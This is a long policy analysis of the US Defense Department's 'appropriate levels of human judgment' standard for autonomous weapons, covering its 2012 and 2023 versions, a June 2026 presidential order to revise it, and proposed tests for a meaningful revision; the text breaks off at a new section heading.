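# Revising the human-judgment standard for military AI as autonomy scales

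## The standard, its terms and the order to rewrite it

The United States Department of Defense requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" when its forces use weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. This standard comes from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the department first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Such weapons predate the policy, as navies have relied since the Cold War on missile defences that can fire without waiting for a person. Cheap drones and target-finding software have since increased the number of machine decisions that one commander may have to answer for. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

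The latest public text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), referred to here as the 2023 directive. Its first policy paragraph obliges developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that "commanders and operators" can exercise the required judgment. This rule, the human-judgment standard, governs only design, so a weapon complies if it leaves its users room to judge. A separate paragraph covers users' conduct in a given operation. It requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such weapons to act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement (a force's orders on when it may fire). The standard applies broadly to judgment over "the use of force" and doesn't mention each target or each shot.

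The phrase appears four more times in the document, where it applies to more than hardware. For example, the armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise such judgment, and the top officials who approve certain autonomous weapons must check for it. None of the five passages explains the phrase. The glossary has 17 entries but doesn't define "appropriate", "human judgment" or "use of force". It defines "operator" as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The word "levels" suggests a scale, but the directive gives no way to measure it, such as a minimum time to decide or a cap on the engagements that one person may oversee.

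Neighbouring paragraphs give the standard some practical content. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, and must otherwise stop or get further input from the operator. Its controls must make clear to trained operators what the machine will do and how to switch functions on and off. But these are separate requirements, and meeting all of them would still not settle how much judgment is enough.

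### From 2012 to 2023

The first version of the directive, dated 21 November 2012, already contained the phrase. The directive was among the earliest government policies on autonomy in weapons, and people misread it almost at once. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recounts that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch took it for the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it had a ten-year lifespan, as every Defense Department directive does. Some observers concluded that the department was only delaying its pursuit of such weapons. Kahn writes that people inside the Pentagon were unsure of the scope and purpose of the extra review the policy required, and some leaders took it for a de facto barrier to developing autonomous systems.

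The reissue of 25 January 2023 was meant to clear this up. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibited no particular weapon. Unlike the old version, the new one refers directly to artificial intelligence, and it ties the use of AI in weapons to the department's ethical principles for AI. It also states explicitly that an existing weapon needs a new review when a modification gives it autonomous functions, and it sets up a working group to help officials through the process. The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, lists the human-judgment standard first among the requirements, in the same words as before and still without a definition.

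The directive's 2012 glossary definitions referred to a "human operator" and to "human control", while the 2023 definitions refer only to an "operator" and "operator control". The change formally leaves the meaning intact, because the glossary defines an operator as a person. But the human element of all three weapon categories now depends on that one entry, so anyone redrafting the directive would be wise to keep it unchanged.

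### Three categories of weapon

The glossary sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The standard example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that its manufacturer openly describes as autonomous. In that mode, it circles over a region for up to nine hours, compares the signals it picks up against a stored library of enemy radars, and attacks the source of a match, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary by Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. People choose the region and the library, but the drone selects the particular radar it attacks.

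An operator-supervised weapon belongs to the same category because it too can select and attack targets without further input. It differs in that it is designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it still fires if they do nothing.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and guide the weapon in, provided the operator still decides what to attack. Some missiles that lock on only after launch also qualify, if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

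A weapon is defined as autonomous by what it "can" do but as semi-autonomous by what its users "intend" it to do, so the same airframe may fit either definition. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. The Altius can complete a whole mission unaided, and Anduril has marketed it as having a supervising operator. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described a practice in which the operator makes the final decision on every target. On this account, policy and habit keep the drone in the semi-autonomous category. A change of orders could move it out of that category, and the 2023 directive would then require new approval, even if the machine itself had not changed.

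The boundary also depends on how broadly an operator can "select" targets. A specific target group is a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security infers from the repeated word "particular" that a class like "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad. The glossary confirms this by expressly excluding a general class of targets, and even a specific model of tank. It does not settle how long a group still counts as a group. In the article's example, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm tracks down and attacks them one at a time, it is hard to tell whether it is still attacking what the commander selected or has begun selecting targets itself.

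### The "human in the loop" error

When people don't use the Pentagon's categories, they usually describe the human role by its position in a "loop" of decision and action. A human *in* the loop must act before the weapon can attack, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. A human *on* the loop watches and can call off the attack, which roughly matches the operator-supervised category.

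US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The phrase appears nowhere in the 2023 directive. The directive's glossary defines weapons that select targets without an operator, and the Pentagon has set out a route for approving them. It would have no reason to do either if it had already forbidden such weapons. Even senior officers have misunderstood the policy. CSIS quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements, who claimed in February 2021 that existing policy obliged him to keep a person in the decision cycle, and a four-star general who expressed a similar belief two months later. Some of the defensive uses the colonel thought forbidden were allowed, and were even exempt from the additional review.

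In 2026, Pentagon spokespeople were still repeating the mistaken claim that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human in the loop. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, quotes a department official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report syndicated by NDTV, contains a more careful statement from the same month. An official promised a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions", without attributing the promise to the directive, and added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

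This may well be an accurate description of practice. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon. But the department can change its practice without amending the directive, and its planners expect to do so. The same Bloomberg story revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The revised doctrine includes the prospect of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", an arrangement known as a human on the loop. It also raises the possibility that the speed of future war will require completely autonomous systems.

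### Why the word is "appropriate"

American diplomats have defended the vagueness of the standard as deliberate. The fullest defence came in April 2016 in Geneva, at United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiaries. Delegates had been discussing "meaningful human control" as a possible requirement for all states. In the American opening statement, *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) objected that the term was subjective and hard to understand. He preferred the Pentagon's own term because, he argued, the relationship between people and machine runs through the whole development and use of a weapon and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". On this view, engineers, testers, trainers and the commander who decides where to send the weapon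 all contribute to the judgment behind an attack.

The U.S. Delegation then made a separate statement about the phrase. According to Just Security's paraphrase, the wording is deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded the American position that no "one size fits all" standard exists and that governments need "flexible policy standards". The level of judgment can therefore vary with the weapon, the setting and the mission.

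This makes military sense. A ship's crew under missile attack has seconds to respond, and its targets have nobody aboard. A patrol looking for fighters in a town may have hours, and a mistake there can kill residents. A rule strict enough for the patrol could leave the ship's crew too little time to stop the missiles. The 2023 directive already allows for this difference by exempting operator-supervised weapons from the extra senior review when they defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or massed attack and fire only at materiel.

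Because the standard is flexible, Reaching Critical Will could not tell at the time how little human judgment would make an individual attack impermissible in the United States' view. Later American papers at the talks did not resolve this. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) emphasized making sure that machines carry out the intentions of commanders and operators, and treated the exercise of human judgment as one of several means to that end. This position is coherent, but it also allows a government to argue that a very reliable weapon needs less judgment from the people who use it, because it already does what they want.

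### What "meaningful human control" asks for

The rival formula, "meaningful human control", has no agreed definition either, but its best-known supporters have been specific about what they want. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016), a coalition of non-governmental groups, called on states to ban lethal autonomous weapons and so keep meaningful human control over target selection and every individual attack. States have been less specific. Human Rights Watch (2018) observed that most delegations had settled on "human control" while a few preferred "intervention" or "judgment", and that some added "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to make clear that the control must not be illusory.

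The American formula requires human judgment, while the campaigners' formula requires human control. A person can finish exercising judgment before the weapon leaves the ground, but control means determining what happens, and the campaigners want it to last until the attack. A commander who has studied an area, satisfied herself that the radars there are military and launched a Harpy drone for an afternoon has certainly exercised judgment over the use of force, possibly enough to count as appropriate. She has still failed the campaigners' standard, because no one controlled the choice of the particular radar. The American formula is also a department's internal policy, which the department can rewrite, whereas the campaigners want theirs in binding law.

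The adjectives matter less. Meier's complaint that "meaningful" is subjective applies equally to "appropriate", a point he did not address. An expert from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took a middle position at the same 2016 meeting. CNAS (2016) argued that human involvement in lethal force is essential whichever adjective is used, but that it need not mean watching the weapon in real time, which nobody does with a cruise missile today. It does mean limiting autonomy tightly enough that a failure cannot become a catastrophe. That position is stricter than the text of the human-judgment standard but does not require control over every attack.

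### The law underneath

Whatever formula a government adopts, its forces remain bound by the law of armed conflict, which the Pentagon calls the law of war. Three of its duties matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If an ammunition truck has parked beside a clinic, the commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the advantage of destroying the truck, with no common unit for comparing them. *Precautions* require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm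 would be excessive. The fullest treaty statement of these duties is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but not ratified it, though it accepts the core of the three duties as binding custom. The duties set a minimum for "appropriate" judgment, since commanders need at least enough to comply. They do not specify how much that is when a weapon strikes hours after the last human decision, and lawyers disagree about it.

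### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Most of it aims to speed the adoption of AI in military and intelligence work. Section 3(a) gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update to Directive 3000.09. It also orders a yearly review of the directive because AI capabilities are changing quickly. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI deliberately and that its systems respect the chain of command and commanders' operational authority. It must also fit the policy in section 2 of the memorandum, which covers adoption, supply, assurance and accountability.

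The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. The closest phrase, "appropriate human oversight", appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors show little regard for it. The memorandum uses three other terms instead. "Chain of command" means the properly designated succession of individuals who hold authority. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed", and "steerability" is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. All three are worth having, but none requires anyone to think about a target. Suppose a lawfully appointed general launches a drone swarm that pursues her objectives faithfully, and her staff can see the results and recall it. The swarm is steerable and controllable, and the chain of command is intact, even if no person considered any of the things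 it destroyed. The section on accountability does not fill this gap, because the duties for which it holds commanders answerable concern censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy.

The memorandum leaves the Secretary free to keep the standard, define it or drop it, so it does not show that the White House wanted the phrase removed. It also requires AI systems to comply with applicable law and policy, including the law of armed conflict. Later that month, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, still promised to keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision", in a statement carried by NDTV.

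That freedom worried some in Congress. Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June to ask how the department would contain the risks if a hurried revision sped up fielding, cut back testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over force. He had received no answer when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. Horowitz, who had left government by then, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to want weapons that work. He thought it would still be useful for Congress to put the central role of people into law.

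No public sign of the reissued directive had appeared by the deadline or by early December 2026, though the Pentagon was moving quickly on other autonomy work. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo with target dates for a new four-star headquarters for drone warfare, and does not mention the directive. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the directive has not been reissued. The department published and announced the 2023 version, but it changed its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without telling anyone, so it could conceivably have updated the directive the same way. The Pentagon's directives website is the first place to check for the rule in force.

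One claim that the update came early is not credible. In June 2026 a trade site published Tech Jacks Solutions' *Trump Signs NSPM-11* (2026), which described the revision as "independently confirmed as having occurred" beside a countdown showing 86 days left to the deadline. The article acknowledged that its sources might reflect an earlier update, and they almost certainly reflected the 2023 reissue. It also misquoted the directive's key phrase as "appropriate levels of human control", which combines wording from the American standard with wording from the campaigners' rival standard.

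## Whether a vague standard can keep its meaning as systems scale

Lawyers have long argued about when a law should use open words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate" and when it should set an exact limit. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of the question, distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts. If the speed limit is 55 miles an hour, drivers know in advance what they may do, and a court only has to find out how fast they went. With a standard, whoever judges the case supplies the content after the act. If the law forbids "excessive" speed, the judge must decide both how fast the driver went and how fast was too fast on that road in that weather. The human-judgment standard is a standard in this sense, because nobody can work out from the directive alone how much judgment a given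 attack needs.

Rules take more work to write than standards because someone has to study the problem first, but they take less work to use because the people applying them don't each have to work out what is required. People can also find out more easily what a published rule requires, so Kaplow expects them to follow it more closely.

The number of decisions therefore matters a great deal. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that Pentagon lawyers need 2,000 hours to write a good rule for one type of strike, and that the rule then saves an hour of work on every decision. A force that makes ten such decisions a year would take 200 years to recover the time, while one that makes a thousand a day would recover it in two days. This assumes that the decisions resemble one another, which may not be true in war. Even so, a larger number of decisions strengthens the case for settling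 more of the standard's content in advance.

Rules set in advance can be detailed. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set. A speed limit can vary with the road, the vehicle and the weather and still be a rule. This weakens the American argument in Geneva that no "one size fits all" standard exists, because that argument applies only to simple rules. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, proposes a detailed alternative. The defence department would publish a grid that crosses five phases of targeting with three tempos and three roles for AI, with a procedure for each combination. The article doesn't supply any of the 45 procedures, and writing them would take the most effort.

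### When vagueness is useful

Exact limits can be arbitrary, since 30 seconds of study may be too long for one target and too short for another. A vague word leaves the decision to the person who has the facts, and may also make that person think. *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law* sets out the case that words like "reasonable" and "excessive" guide people while respecting their intelligence more than a precise rule does. An officer told to use appropriate judgment has to ask what the judgment is for, which isn't necessary when the instruction is only to wait 30 seconds.

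According to the same work, the case against such words is that people may apply them to their own conduct in one way and officials may later apply them in another. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, quoted in *§ 5.02 Statutory Clarity*, thought this was how law works. He said a man's fate often depends on his estimating some matter of degree as the jury later estimates it, which assumes that there will be a jury.

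Part of the philosophical defence of vague law holds only where there is a judge. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that courts frequently cannot decide a case just by giving effect to what the law requires, because the law leaves it undecided. He denies that this defeats the rule of law, partly because judges have an independent duty to resolve disputes the law has left open.

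Even plain descriptive words need someone to decide whether they apply in borderline cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v Burr*, a 1951 English case about a man who put a chicken coop on wheels and took it on the road without proper tyres. The law required tyres on any "vehicle" to protect road surfaces. The magistrates and the appeal court understood the word equally well but disagreed about whether the coop was a vehicle. The appeal court ordered a conviction, and a ruling of that kind can bind later courts as well as the parties. A Pentagon glossary entry for "appropriate" would also leave borderline cases, so it matters who has the authority to decide them.

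### How courts fill "reasonable care"

The law of negligence shows the process at its best. People who injure others by failing to take reasonable care must pay for the harm. "Reasonable care" by itself is about as vague as "appropriate levels of human judgment", but courts have given it meaning case by case. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court considered the case of a driver killed by a train at a crossing with a poor view. Justice Holmes tried to turn the standard into a rule, writing that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out to look.

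The rule that drivers who couldn't see the track must get out and look lasted seven years. In *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), a truck driver stopped, looked and listened at a crossing where parked boxcars blocked his view, then drove on and was hit by a train. Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out may be useless, since a train can arrive while the driver is climbing back in. He limited the earlier decision and returned the question to the jury. A reader of the two cases learns much more about care at a railway crossing than the words "reasonable care" convey, including why one tempting rule was a bad one.

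This was possible because injured people had a reason to sue, the judges belonged to neither side, and the courts published the facts and their reasons, so that later judges, insurers and railways could use them. The process was slow, but the number of trains did not grow a hundredfold while the Court was considering a case.

### What fills "appropriate"

No court rules on whether a weapon or a commander has met the human-judgment standard. The nearest substitute is senior review, in which top officials must check that certain autonomous weapons meet the standard before approving them. Human Rights Watch's assessment of the 2023 directive cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through that review. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. Senior reviewers had therefore apparently issued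 no rulings on the standard in its first seven years, and outsiders cannot read any decisions they have made since.

Secrecy alone need not make the standard lose its meaning. Classified rulings could still guide people with clearances if the department kept the rulings, gave reasons for them and circulated them to later reviewers. The public record does not show whether the department does this.

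The department can also change the text, and nobody outside it is responsible for interpreting the change. The 2012 directive defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The 2023 version refers to force "against" people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Human Rights Watch reads this as narrower, because it seems to leave out an attack that hits the intended target but also wrecks civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official said the change was meant to broaden the definition. In negligence law, a judge would eventually choose between two such readings, but here the department can use whichever suits the case.

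The reissue also dropped the word "control" from a passage about failures. The official told the same briefing that "control" had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from "judgment". That is a fair reason to remove the word, but it applies equally to "judgment", which the reissue kept.

Another department's experience shows that an agency can rewrite its own AI rules to let an official waive them. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, the Department of Homeland Security quietly reissued its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses. The officer must consult others, document the reasons and stay within the law. The reissue also changed which uses of AI require human oversight. It kept the ban on arrests and searches based solely on AI output, but the officer can now waive that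 ban unless a higher law forbids it.

American constitutional lawyers worry about a similar arrangement in policing. *Vagueness Attacks on Searches and Seizures* describes how a very open-ended criminal law lets the police watch what someone does, define the crime to cover it and then make the arrest. The Pentagon can likewise look at what a weapon does before defining "appropriate", but its incentive is to define the word so that the weapon passes.

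Short-staffed organizations also tend to neglect loose internal guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project, about a 2021 memo with six broad tenets for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and a memo has less authority than a directive. But these officials were the people best placed to make the tenets specific, and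 several had not done so.

The Pentagon can write specific rules for human review of AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect in September 2026 and treats AI-generated code as unverified input. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security, and teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. Code is easier to regulate than combat because it can be held until someone reviews it. Still, it is a little odd that the department has written down more about human review of AI-generated code than about human judgment over force.

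### The comparison with "feasible precautions"

Much of the law of armed conflict relies on vague words that keep their meaning without courts to define them. Attackers must take "feasible" precautions to spare civilians, for example, but judges seldom rule on what that involves. The 1980 protocol on incendiary weapons, which the United States has joined, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. Although this definition is hardly more specific, the duty leads planners to keep lists of sites they must not strike, estimate civilian harm before an attack, choose smaller bombs and wait until a street has emptied.

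The treaty standard gets its content from military manuals, training, legal advisers, commentaries and decades of argument about particular attacks. Governments and their critics argue about the same words, often in public. No single government can rewrite the treaties when the words become inconvenient, and some breaches can lead to a criminal trial, even if few do.

The human-judgment standard has some of this support because operators receive training in it and allies use related phrases. The Cove compares the standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and regards all three as closely related and based on the same law. Over time, allied lawyers could develop a shared understanding of "appropriate", much as they have with "feasible". But they would need examples to argue about, and the United States could still change its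 own version alone.

The comparison also suggests that the older law will not be enough by itself. In The Cove's account, an Australian officer must decide on a strike that a partner's AI model has recommended. He knows that distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply, but published Australian doctrine has no settled way to apply any of them to the recommendation. His situation is new, and soldiers worked out what "feasible" means from situations they had already faced.

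### Three things that scale changes

People often speak of scale as one problem. It is at least three, and each does something different to the word "judgment".

As systems scale, each person answers for more decisions. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports that US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran in early 2026, and that AI-assisted systems helped it reach that pace. The figure does not show how many people shared the approvals. But as each person's load grows, they stop judging individual targets and start judging types of target, or the software that proposes them. An officer who lets a system nominate radar vans but not ordinary lorries may have thought very hard about it, but she has judged a policy rather than each target. If she is wrong about what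 radar vans look like, the mistake recurs in every attack instead of being limited to one van.

At this point somebody also has to turn the standard into a rule, because software cannot apply the word "appropriate". An engineer has to choose a number, such as how confident the system must be before it puts a vehicle on the list. A vague directive leaves that choice to whoever configures the system rather than to the commander, possibly a contractor whose reasons the commander never hears.

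The time available for each decision can shrink even when the number of decisions does not grow. The officer in The Cove's account has 90 seconds to authorize a strike, and his legal adviser has 30 seconds to advise him. A partner's intelligence cell, whose members he has never met, spent 16 hours building the case, and the model's confidence is 0.94. He cannot form his own view of the target in that time, so his "judgment" becomes a decision about whether to trust the cell's work. He improvises a procedure, asks the partner's staff a question and approves the strike. It goes well, which the article attributes to luck. Extra staff would help with a long queue of targets but would do little for this officer, who needed someone to settle the procedure and the questions before his shift began.

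The hardest change to deal with is the spread of one decision across many parts. Just Security expects that autonomy may shift from residing mainly in the weapon to residing in a network of connected platforms. It also cites the company Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. One program might flag a building, another rank it, a third match it with a drone and a fourth set the time, with people checking some of the steps. Each of those people could truthfully claim to have exercised judgment, even though nobody had judged the attack as a whole.

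Good judgments about each part of a system do not guarantee a good judgment about the whole. In a hypothetical chain of five steps, each step is right 95 per cent of the time, errors are independent, no later step catches an earlier mistake and any mistake spoils the result. Each step looks reliable on its own, but the whole chain is right only about 77 per cent of the time. NOTUS describes a strike that raises the same difficulty. Early in the Iran war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their records labelled a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. The account leaves open what part, if any, software played in choosing the target. But an officer who approved such a strike could have judged carefully while relying on a label that someone else had failed to update. More officers or more time would not necessarily have helped, unless one of the officers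 had the job of questioning the label.

### The argument over the wording

Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the standard's drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. The phrase did survive from 2012 to 2023 while the technology changed enormously, whereas a minimum decision time or a cap on drones per operator written in 2012 would probably be outdated now. The reissue also made the process around the phrase more exact. As Human Rights Watch notes, it calls for a new review when a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the reviewers approved. But an adaptable standard can also weaken. If operators spend less and less time on each target, and each new level of judgment seems appropriate because it is only slightly below the last, the standard will not prevent the decline. Without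 a record of earlier decisions, nobody can show that the level has fallen.

Critics of the directive often conflate two complaints. Human Rights Watch uses the word "loopholes" for the power to waive senior review, for example in cases of "urgent military need". It separately objects that the directive does not make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The two problems compound each other, because a waiver can remove the only occasion on which top officials have to ask what "appropriate" means. Part of the group's remedy, a ban on weapons that lack "meaningful human control", would leave reviewers with another vague adjective. The group also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which is much clearer. Its question about who decides may be the most useful part of the critique, because a good answer would improve even a vague text.

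Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, complicates the case for precision. He observes that the undefined phrase let officials insist they were not building killer robots, but he also worries about the clarity of the reissue, because its better-organized review and flow chart show weapon designers how to get approval step by step. This is a real danger. A checklist is still an improvement if some weapons can fail it, but if every weapon passes, it has the same defect as a vague phrase that every weapon satisfies.

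Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology will be outdated in six months, and that all anyone can do is try to keep up while watching what adversaries do. If he is right, even the yearly review that Trump ordered would leave the directive out of date for half of every year. But some parts of a policy last longer than others. A list of approved sensors may well be outdated within months, while a duty to find out how old the target data are would have made sense even in 1944. His point is a good reason to keep technical figures where officials can revise them quickly, but a weak reason to leave the duty itself undefined.

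Just Security takes a middle position, calling for tighter definitions without an overhaul. It asks the Pentagon to explain how narrowly defined a specific target group must be and where agentic systems belong. Its best argument is that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, so soldiers, companies and Congress need shared words for what a weapon does. Clear categories would also settle many cases easily, but they would not settle how much judgment is enough. An official could put every weapon in the right category and still not know whether the operator of a semi-autonomous one had given a target enough thought. And if autonomy does move from the weapon into the network, better definitions of weapon types will cover less and less of the problem.

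### Four tests of a meaningful revision

A reissued directive could keep the word "appropriate" and still mean more than the present one, or replace it and mean less. The four tests proposed here, which have no official standing, can help determine which has happened.

*The text should forbid some realistic conduct.* Its drafters should be able to describe something the text forbids that a competent, well-meaning unit might be tempted to do next month. An obviously criminal act doesn't count, since other law already forbids it. "Operators will exercise appropriate judgment" fails this test unless another part of the text specifies what appropriate judgment requires. "No one may approve a strike on a building without checking when the target data were last verified" may not be the best rule, but it passes because a tired officer with a long list might well skip the check.

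*Two reviewers with the same file reach the same answer.* American courts ask something similar of ordinary laws. The First Amendment Encyclopedia explains that in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972) the Supreme Court called for "explicit standards" so that officials would not apply a law arbitrarily. The Pentagon could test this by having two teams review the same past cases separately, but it would have to allow for chance agreement. Suppose each team approves 90 per cent of the files more or less at random. They will agree on 82 per cent by chance, because they will both approve 81 per cent and both reject 1 per cent. If they actually agree on 85 per cent, that is only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects for this, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Here it would be (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Reviewers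 can also agree perfectly by approving everything, so a text has to pass the test of forbidding something as well.

*A breach shows in the records.* An inspector with the right clearance should be able to pick an attack and find out whether the people involved did what the text required. That is possible only if the duty covers things that can be recorded, such as what the operator saw, when she saw it, which version of the software produced it and what she could have changed. If the text makes it a breach to approve a target before the picture has loaded, an inspector can find that breach in the logs, even though no log can prove that the operator was thinking.

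*The text still makes clear what is required when the number of weapons rises a hundredfold.* If a commander with 10 drones is given 1,000, the text might require more operators, tighter limits or a fresh approval, or it might allow the larger force as it is. Readers should be able to tell which applies without asking the commander. Limits that cover only the single weapon can miss the effect of numbers. If each drone has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong thing on a mission (again an invented figure), 10 drones will produce about one wrong attack every ten missions, while 1,000 drones will produce about ten every mission. A text that sets only a failure rate per drone would permit both forces, because each drone is as reliable as before.

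## Defining which decisions the standard covers

A revised standard could pass all four of these tests and still have little effect if most of the decisions behind a strike fall outside it. The 2023 directive applies to weapon systems, but people and software make many of the important decisions before anyone picks a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the human-judgment standard requires people to take part in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use a weapon, but not to control it by hand. Yet the reason for attacking one truck and not another may come from software that the directive doesn't cover.

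### From detection to strike

In a hypothetical example, an army division is hunting for rocket launchers. An officer approves a target, and a loitering munition (an explosive drone that can circle before it attacks) flies out to destroy it.

| Step | Who or what does it | Does the 2023 directive apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Film a valley | Unarmed drone | No, because the drone carries no weapon |
| Label one vehicle a probable launcher | Image software on a server | No, if the software is not part of a weapon system |
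| Propose the vehicle as a target | Decision-support system | No, for the same reason |
| Rank it above 30 others and suggest a munition | Decision-support system | No, for the same reason |
| Approve the attack | Officer | Yes, she must act "with appropriate care" |
| Find the launcher again and dive on it | Loitering munition | Yes, including its design and testing |

The directive therefore applies only to the last two steps. Whether it covers a program can depend on where the program runs. If the labelling program runs on the munition, it is part of the weapon, so its developers must test it as the directive requires and give the operator an understandable display. The directive requires neither if the same program runs on a server.

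Whether the directive applies also depends on the munition. It excludes unguided munitions and those an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided ones. If the officer passes the launcher's position to a battery firing unguided shells, the directive and its human-judgment standard no longer apply to any of the six steps, even though software found, proposed and ranked the target as before. She must still follow the law of armed conflict.

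### What the directive leaves out

The Department of Defense lists seven exclusions. Four are unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. Most of these cannot choose a target, although a mine needs no further human decision to attack whatever sets it off. The other three are cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

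The last of these was not on the Department of Defense's 2012 list. Adding it may have changed little, since the directive was about weapons anyway. The addition does make it harder to argue that targeting software falls within the directive's purpose. A lawyer who wanted to include such software would now have to show that it is part of a weapon system, a term for which the glossary only refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms. In the commentary *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group behind the original directive, points to a similar clarification in the opening lines, where the words "armed platforms" make clear that the policy does not cover unarmed surveillance drones.

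The cyberspace exclusion leaves out some decisions that could kill people. A program that spreads through an enemy's power grid and automatically selects which substations to shut down could cut power to a hospital, and the harm could be as bad as a bomb's. It may make sense to regulate such programs separately, since a limit on geographic area, for instance, means little on a computer network. But the exclusion doesn't refer to an equivalent rule elsewhere, and a drafter who keeps the exclusion should add such a rule.

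### Software that recommends and software that plans

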